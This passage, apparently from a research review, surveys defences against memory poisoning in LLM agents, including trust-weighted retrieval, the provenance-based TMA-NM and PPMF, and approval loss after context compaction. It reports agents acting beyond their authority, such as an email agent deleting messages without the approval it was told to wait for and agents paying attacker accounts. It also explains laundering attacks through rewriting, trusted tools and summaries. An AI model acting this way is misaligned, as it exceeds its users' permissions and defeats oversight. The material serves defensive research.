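The other collection contained no false memories, but the exchanges with the true answers were untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 (103 of 120 questions) without the trust term to 0.042 (5 of 120) with the corrected weights. With those weights, the agent received none of the true evidence for any question. It mostly said that it didn't know, which is better than giving a false answer but still makes the memory nearly useless.

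Aegis excluded all the true but untrusted evidence because any trusted memory within 0.544 of it in similarity ranks above it, and the agent sees only the top 15 memories. Among 250 exchanges with the same person, 15 such memories are easy to find. Text written to resemble the question has a better chance of getting through. In the original attack, untrusted false memories still took 8.8 percent of the places at the same weights.

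Real stores will usually fall between these extremes. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of the answers depend on untrusted evidence, the agent will lose about a tenth of its correct answers. For the print shop, the share could be much larger on questions about suppliers, because the assistant learns about Northfield from web pages, tools and other companies' messages, and Aegis would treat nearly all of these as untrusted.

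Karunanidhi concludes that no weight for the trust term would work. The false memories led the true evidence by 0.32, so a margin large enough to stop them will also stop true untrusted evidence, unless that evidence leads the trusted memories by an unusually large amount. The argument is strong, but the paper tested only two margins, 0.175 and 0.544, and one similarity measure. A margin just above 0.32 might have lost less of the true evidence.

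### Reserving places instead of lowering scores

The paper's alternative is to limit how many retrieved memories can be untrusted. For example, Aegis might give the agent the 12 best trusted memories and the three best untrusted ones. Untrusted text could then fill only three of the 15 places, however closely it matched the question, and trusted memories could not take those three. If the only report of Calder's purchase came from a website, the assistant would probably still see it.

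Karunanidhi neither built nor tested the quota, and its effect would depend heavily on its size. In the attack already described, the false memories took three of the 15 places, so a quota of three would have admitted all of them. A quota of one would still have admitted the false memory most similar to each question, leaving no room for a true untrusted report that contradicted it.

Limiting the number of places each origin can take would help with part of this. If the software could tell that three false web pages came from the same author, it could give them one of the three places and leave the others for different sources. This would require provenance that follows content through copies and trusted tools, and an attacker with three unconnected websites could still fill all three places. The agent would also have to decide how far to believe what it read. In Schuster and colleagues'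 experiments, showing a social media claim twice was enough to outweigh a government source, so retrieving the right mix of memories doesn't ensure that a model will weigh them well.

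## TMA-NM and PPMF: letting provenance decide what a memory may authorise

Aegis selects which memories an agent sees, but the language model still controls how the agent uses them. Ordinary software can take over part of that control by recording what each memory may authorise and blocking a payment that relies on a memory without enough authority, regardless of the model's confidence in that memory. This requires records of where memories came from, which few agents have. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current systems have no robust way to track the source of stored entries, and that defences against hidden instructions don't fully protect against memory poisoning.

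### Authority is not a degree of belief

A calendar tool can establish that Tuesday at three is free, but not that the user wants to book it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, use a similar example to explain that a claim has authority for a particular use, and that authority isn't a ranking of claims by truth or confidence. An assistant may therefore be almost certain of a claim and still not be authorised to act on that claim alone.

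The test of whether agents act on a claim only when its source authorises the action used 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, which authorised a later action. In the other, the same claim came from a source that couldn't authorise the action, such as an outside report. Seven models then received a memory of the claim and a task that depended on it.

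| What the memory contained | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim and an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim, source and authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Naming the source in words helped only a little, as Kwon also found. The label worked much better than Kwon's "unverified" tag, perhaps because it concerned permission rather than truth, or because these models are newer. But a model can ignore a label. GPT-5.4 mini saw the label alongside the claim and still acted in 33 percent of the unauthorised cases.

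Zhan and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims ended up with more authority than their source had. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. When the researchers had a model identify the message behind each memory, and software turned the speaker's role into a label, unauthorised actions in a full test fell from 59 out of 350 to none, while completed authorised tasks went from 139 to 140.

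### How TMA-NM controls an action

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes TMA-NM, which uses software outside the model to limit what each memory may authorise. When the agent writes a memory, the software records whether the content came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Content from the user or a trusted tool may support consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes may only inform its answers, and untrusted content can't support a consequential action without further confirmation.

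The software sets the label according to the channel through which the content arrived, never according to claims in the content about itself. Everything derived from the content inherits the label, a rule called origin propagation. If the assistant summarises an untrusted page, the summary is also untrusted. A trusted tool's output is untrusted if any of its inputs is, which closes the route that defeated Nous.

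Suppose a web page gives a new bank account for Northfield's invoices, and the print shop's assistant saves the number in its own words. A month later an invoice arrives, and the model proposes paying that account. The software traces the number to the web page and holds the payment until either two independent trusted sources, perhaps the shop's supplier records and the bank, confirm the account or the owner gives fresh approval. Five web pages with the same number would not count as confirmation. The owner's approval covers one payment of a given amount to a given account.

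### Three theorems about a small model

Louck considers three ways laundering can hide an untrusted origin: the agent rewrites the content, a trusted tool passes it on, or several planted items appear to confirm one another. Louck proves three theorems with a program that checks every state a simplified memory system can reach.

The first is that laundering can defeat any system that bases its decisions on a memory's content or on a derivation record that rewriting can break. The second is that a system must fix a memory's origin when it writes the memory. Otherwise, an untrusted item can end up authorising an action. The third is that fixing the origin at that point, and requiring either two trusted sources or a fresh approval, is enough to prevent this.

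The simplified system had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. For the third theorem, the program checked all 3,270 reachable states. It also verified that no single step from any state that satisfies a slightly stronger condition can break the rule. Louck argues by hand that this reasoning extends to any number of memories and sessions.

The third theorem is partly true by design, since the model's condition for acting is also its condition for being secure. The check adds assurance that no sequence of writing, rewriting and confirming bypasses the rule. The first theorem shows that content checks can fail, but not how often they do.

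### Results on eight models

Louck therefore also measured how often attacks succeeded, using eight models and consequential actions such as payments and data transfers. "Lineage" in the table means following the record of how each memory was derived, and trusting the memory if that record is inconclusive.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions taken without asking |
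|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Louck implemented the rival defences as simple rules. The content scorer was weak because it allowed an action if any supporting memory looked harmless or if two memories agreed. In a smaller test on three models, a language model judged the memories instead. At a setting that let every legitimate action through, only 26 percent of laundered attacks succeeded. The judge stopped all the attacks only when it blocked every action, including the legitimate ones.

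A stricter lineage rule, which treated memories with inconclusive records as untrusted, stopped every attack that relied on the agent's rewriting, but 74 percent of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded. It also blocked every legitimate action whose record was inconclusive.

TMA-NM also worked with Mem0. Attacks on six models succeeded half the time without TMA-NM and never with it, and the agents completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way. TMA-NM worked because it kept the origin labels in its own record, where Mem0's rewriting couldn't change them.

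All the defences in the table allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed. TMA-NM sends other actions based on untrusted content to the user for approval, and Louck hasn't measured how often that would happen. A small supplier's new bank account may appear in only one trusted source, or none, so the print shop's owner might have to approve most such changes by hand.

### When the labels or the sources are wrong

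These guarantees require correct channel labels. A newsletter article that the owner pastes into the chat would gain the owner's authority, and a hacked supplier database would keep its trusted label while supplying false account numbers.

Requiring two sources limits the damage from one bad source, but only if the two are independent. Louck tested this on three models by making trusted sources vouch for the attacker's value. Attacks using one such source never succeeded. Attacks using two sources that shared an upstream provider succeeded 67 percent of the time when the software counted the sources separately, but never when it recorded the shared provider and counted them as one. Attacks using two independent sources also succeeded 67 percent of the time, and raising the threshold to three stopped them. The software has to know about the shared provider in advance; truth discovery had the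 same problem with copied web pages.

The software must also work out which memory supplied the account number in a proposed payment. This is easy if the number appears unchanged in a labelled memory. It is harder if the model has put the number together from several fragments, and Louck acknowledges that TMA-NM may miss such cases.

### PPMF: matching authority to risk

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory firewall called PPMF, which has six levels of authority. From lowest to highest, they are unknown origin, external content, trusted tools, the user's history, the user's recorded confirmation and the system itself. The level an action needs depends on the harm it could do.

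| Action | Lowest authority required |
|---|---|
| Search or read a page | External content |
| Open a saved workflow or account page | User's history |
| Send, delete, buy or change a password | User's recorded confirmation |

A claim can have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its supporting sources

Suppose the assistant has a stored instruction to pay Northfield's monthly invoice into a particular account. The monthly payment comes from the owner's history, but the account number comes from a web page. The instruction has only the authority of external content, so the assistant may use it to look something up but not to pay. Under TMA-NM, two trusted tools could release the payment, but PPMF requires the user's confirmation for every purchase.

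Taking the lowest level makes sense when a claim needs all its sources together, but it is too strict when any one of them would do. Suppose the owner regularly uses Calder's ordering page, and an unknown website also mentions its address. Taken literally, the rule lowers the address to the level of external content, and the assistant is no longer allowed to open the page from memory. An outsider could cause this on purpose. Green and colleagues' polynomials suggest taking the lowest level where a derivation multiplies sources and the highest where it adds alternatives. The owner's history would then be enough for the assistant to open the page.

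In tests with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 93 percent of attacks on invented scenarios succeeded without a defence. A content filter reduced this to 20 percent but blocked half the legitimate actions. PPMF stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. It did the same on a set of 3,680 web pages, where a filter for hidden instructions let 61 percent of attacks through.

These tests gave PPMF an advantage similar to the one in Aegis's first experiment. Every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation, and none of the malicious ones did, so the labels separated them perfectly. The results show that the software applies its rule correctly, but not how often it would block real users' ordinary requests.

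Xu and colleagues also tested PPMF with damaged labels. When a fifth of the provenance labels were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions allowed fell to 81 percent. About 9 percent of attacks succeeded when 10 percent of confirmations were forged, and about 11 percent succeeded when 10 percent of risk labels wrongly marked an action as read-only. In these last two tests, attacks succeeded about as often as the labels were wrong, because PPMF does not check any further.

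### Permissions that change in memory

A memory can name the right source and still misstate what that source allowed. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. A manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. A routine purchasing record later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory system adopts the wider wording, and the agent orders refreshments that nobody had approved.

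The researchers tested seven models that updated a structured memory as new messages arrived. In finance, the memories wrongly permitted up to 45.4 percent of unauthorised requests. When a memory contained such an error, agents acted on it 99 percent of the time. After the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, only one of 390 unauthorised requests went through.

Checking sources reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5 to 7.3 percent, but it also reduced legitimate ones from 93.1 to 53.2 percent. The check rejected valid permissions that also cited a colleague with no power to grant them. It accepted permissions that cited the right manager but gave the wrong scope or had since been withdrawn. It worked better to go back to the original evidence, as Skyrms's diary does, and rebuild the memory from the full history after every three batches of messages. On average, this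 let through 4.3 percent of unauthorised requests, compared with 27.7 percent for continuous updating, but it used up to three times as much input.

### Approvals after a conversation is compressed

Limits on what an agent may do can also disappear within a single session. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Cerruti and colleagues, an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages in February 2026 after compaction dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting.

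*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the problem with an agent instructed to suggest email deletions but wait for approval before acting. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. Restating the instruction to wait reduced this to 13 sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a November survey, cites tests in which compaction preserved only 17 percent of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints and storing them separately preserved most of them.

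Compaction can also add permissions. Some security software reads the user's request, works out what the agent may do, and blocks everything else. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, examined 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the product inserted the model's summary as a message from the user. Security software that reads the latest user message would therefore treat the summary, including anything it repeats from a web page, as the user's own words. TMA-NM and PPMF both depend on the channel label, which is wrong in this case.

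In one experiment, the user gave the landlord's bank account, and a notice that the agent read gave a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the compacted summary allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91 percent of cases, or 59 percent when a newer model derived them. Permissions based on the user's messages never allowed this.

Fei and colleagues proved a limit on what any security check can achieve from text alone:

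share of genuine records accepted − share of forged records accepted ≤ D

D is the total variation distance between genuine and forged text, which is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if they never look alike. If D is 0.1, a check that accepts 95 percent of genuine notices must accept at least 85 percent of forged ones. This bound goes further than Louck's first theorem because it quantifies how badly such a check must perform. It also helps explain why newer models flagged hidden instructions in nearly every summary that kept the attacker's details but rarely flagged a bare account number, since honest notices contain account numbers but not instructions to an AI system.

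The researchers give the security software a signed, complete and unaltered list of the user's messages, while the agent goes on reading the summary. The list must be complete because, if a cancellation were missing, the software would still accept the old approval. In 40 attacked sessions where the agent read the summary, no attacker's action succeeded. But if the user says only to pay the account in the notice, the user's message doesn't identify the right account, so the software has to authenticate the notice.

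OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026, so that its reviewing model treats summaries as the assistant's words. When researchers planted a false payment instruction in a stored summary, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments and the new version approved none.

### Draft standards for memory provenance

An agent's labels are of little use to another company's software unless the two share a format. Several people have proposed formats to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) separates three questions: why the agent believed it should act, whether it had permission, and what it did. A record could then show that an agent carried out a permitted payment correctly, but did so because of a belief from a quarantined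 source. Rampalli warns that a reference to an authorisation proves nothing until somebody follows and checks it.

Another July 2026 draft on the IETF's site, about agent memory architecture, describes memory as stored information with explicit controls on its scope, lifetime, provenance and use. In August, Ferro and Schrock proposed a signed record of exactly which memories the software sent to a model (*Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, 2026). They explicitly don't claim that this record shows whether the model used the memories or had permission to act.

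None of these is a standard. Both July documents are first versions, intended only as information, and expire in January 2027 unless renewed or replaced. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF warns against citing one as anything other than work in progress.

### Does this leave beliefs unprotected?

TMA-NM controls the assistant's actions but not its answers. Louck reports that planted memories continued to bias answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM. The assistant could refuse to pay an account whose details came from a web page and still tell the owner that the account is correct.

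This is a serious gap, because the owner's approval can release a payment. If the assistant's answers have convinced the owner that Calder bought Northfield, the owner may approve the payment in good faith. The software would then receive a genuine approval. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude from PPMF's guarantee cases in which an attacker tricks the user into confirming. Bad advice can also do harm without any action by the agent, for instance if the owner drops a good supplier because of a planted rumour.

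Still, it makes sense to protect actions first. Software can guarantee that a payment is blocked, but not that a model weighs a doubtful report correctly. A mistaken payment is also harder to undo than a mistaken sentence. Protecting actions also lets the assistant keep using untrusted memories to answer questions, whereas Aegis's stricter weights hid true reports along with false ones.

An approval request could close part of the gap by showing the evidence. An owner who sees only "Pay Calder $1,000?" may approve it quickly, but one who sees "This account number comes from one web page, and no trusted source confirms it" has a reason to phone Northfield first. Neither paper tested whether people would read such a warning or soon start to ignore it.

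Authority also can't replace credence when the source is trusted. If the owner says "I think the account ends in 52", TMA-NM treats the number as the user's and lets the payment through, although the owner has expressed doubt. To catch this, the assistant would have to check before paying that the account number has enough authority and that the credence that it is right exceeds the shop's threshold. The owner's guess would fail the credence check, and a web page repeated five times would fail the authority check.
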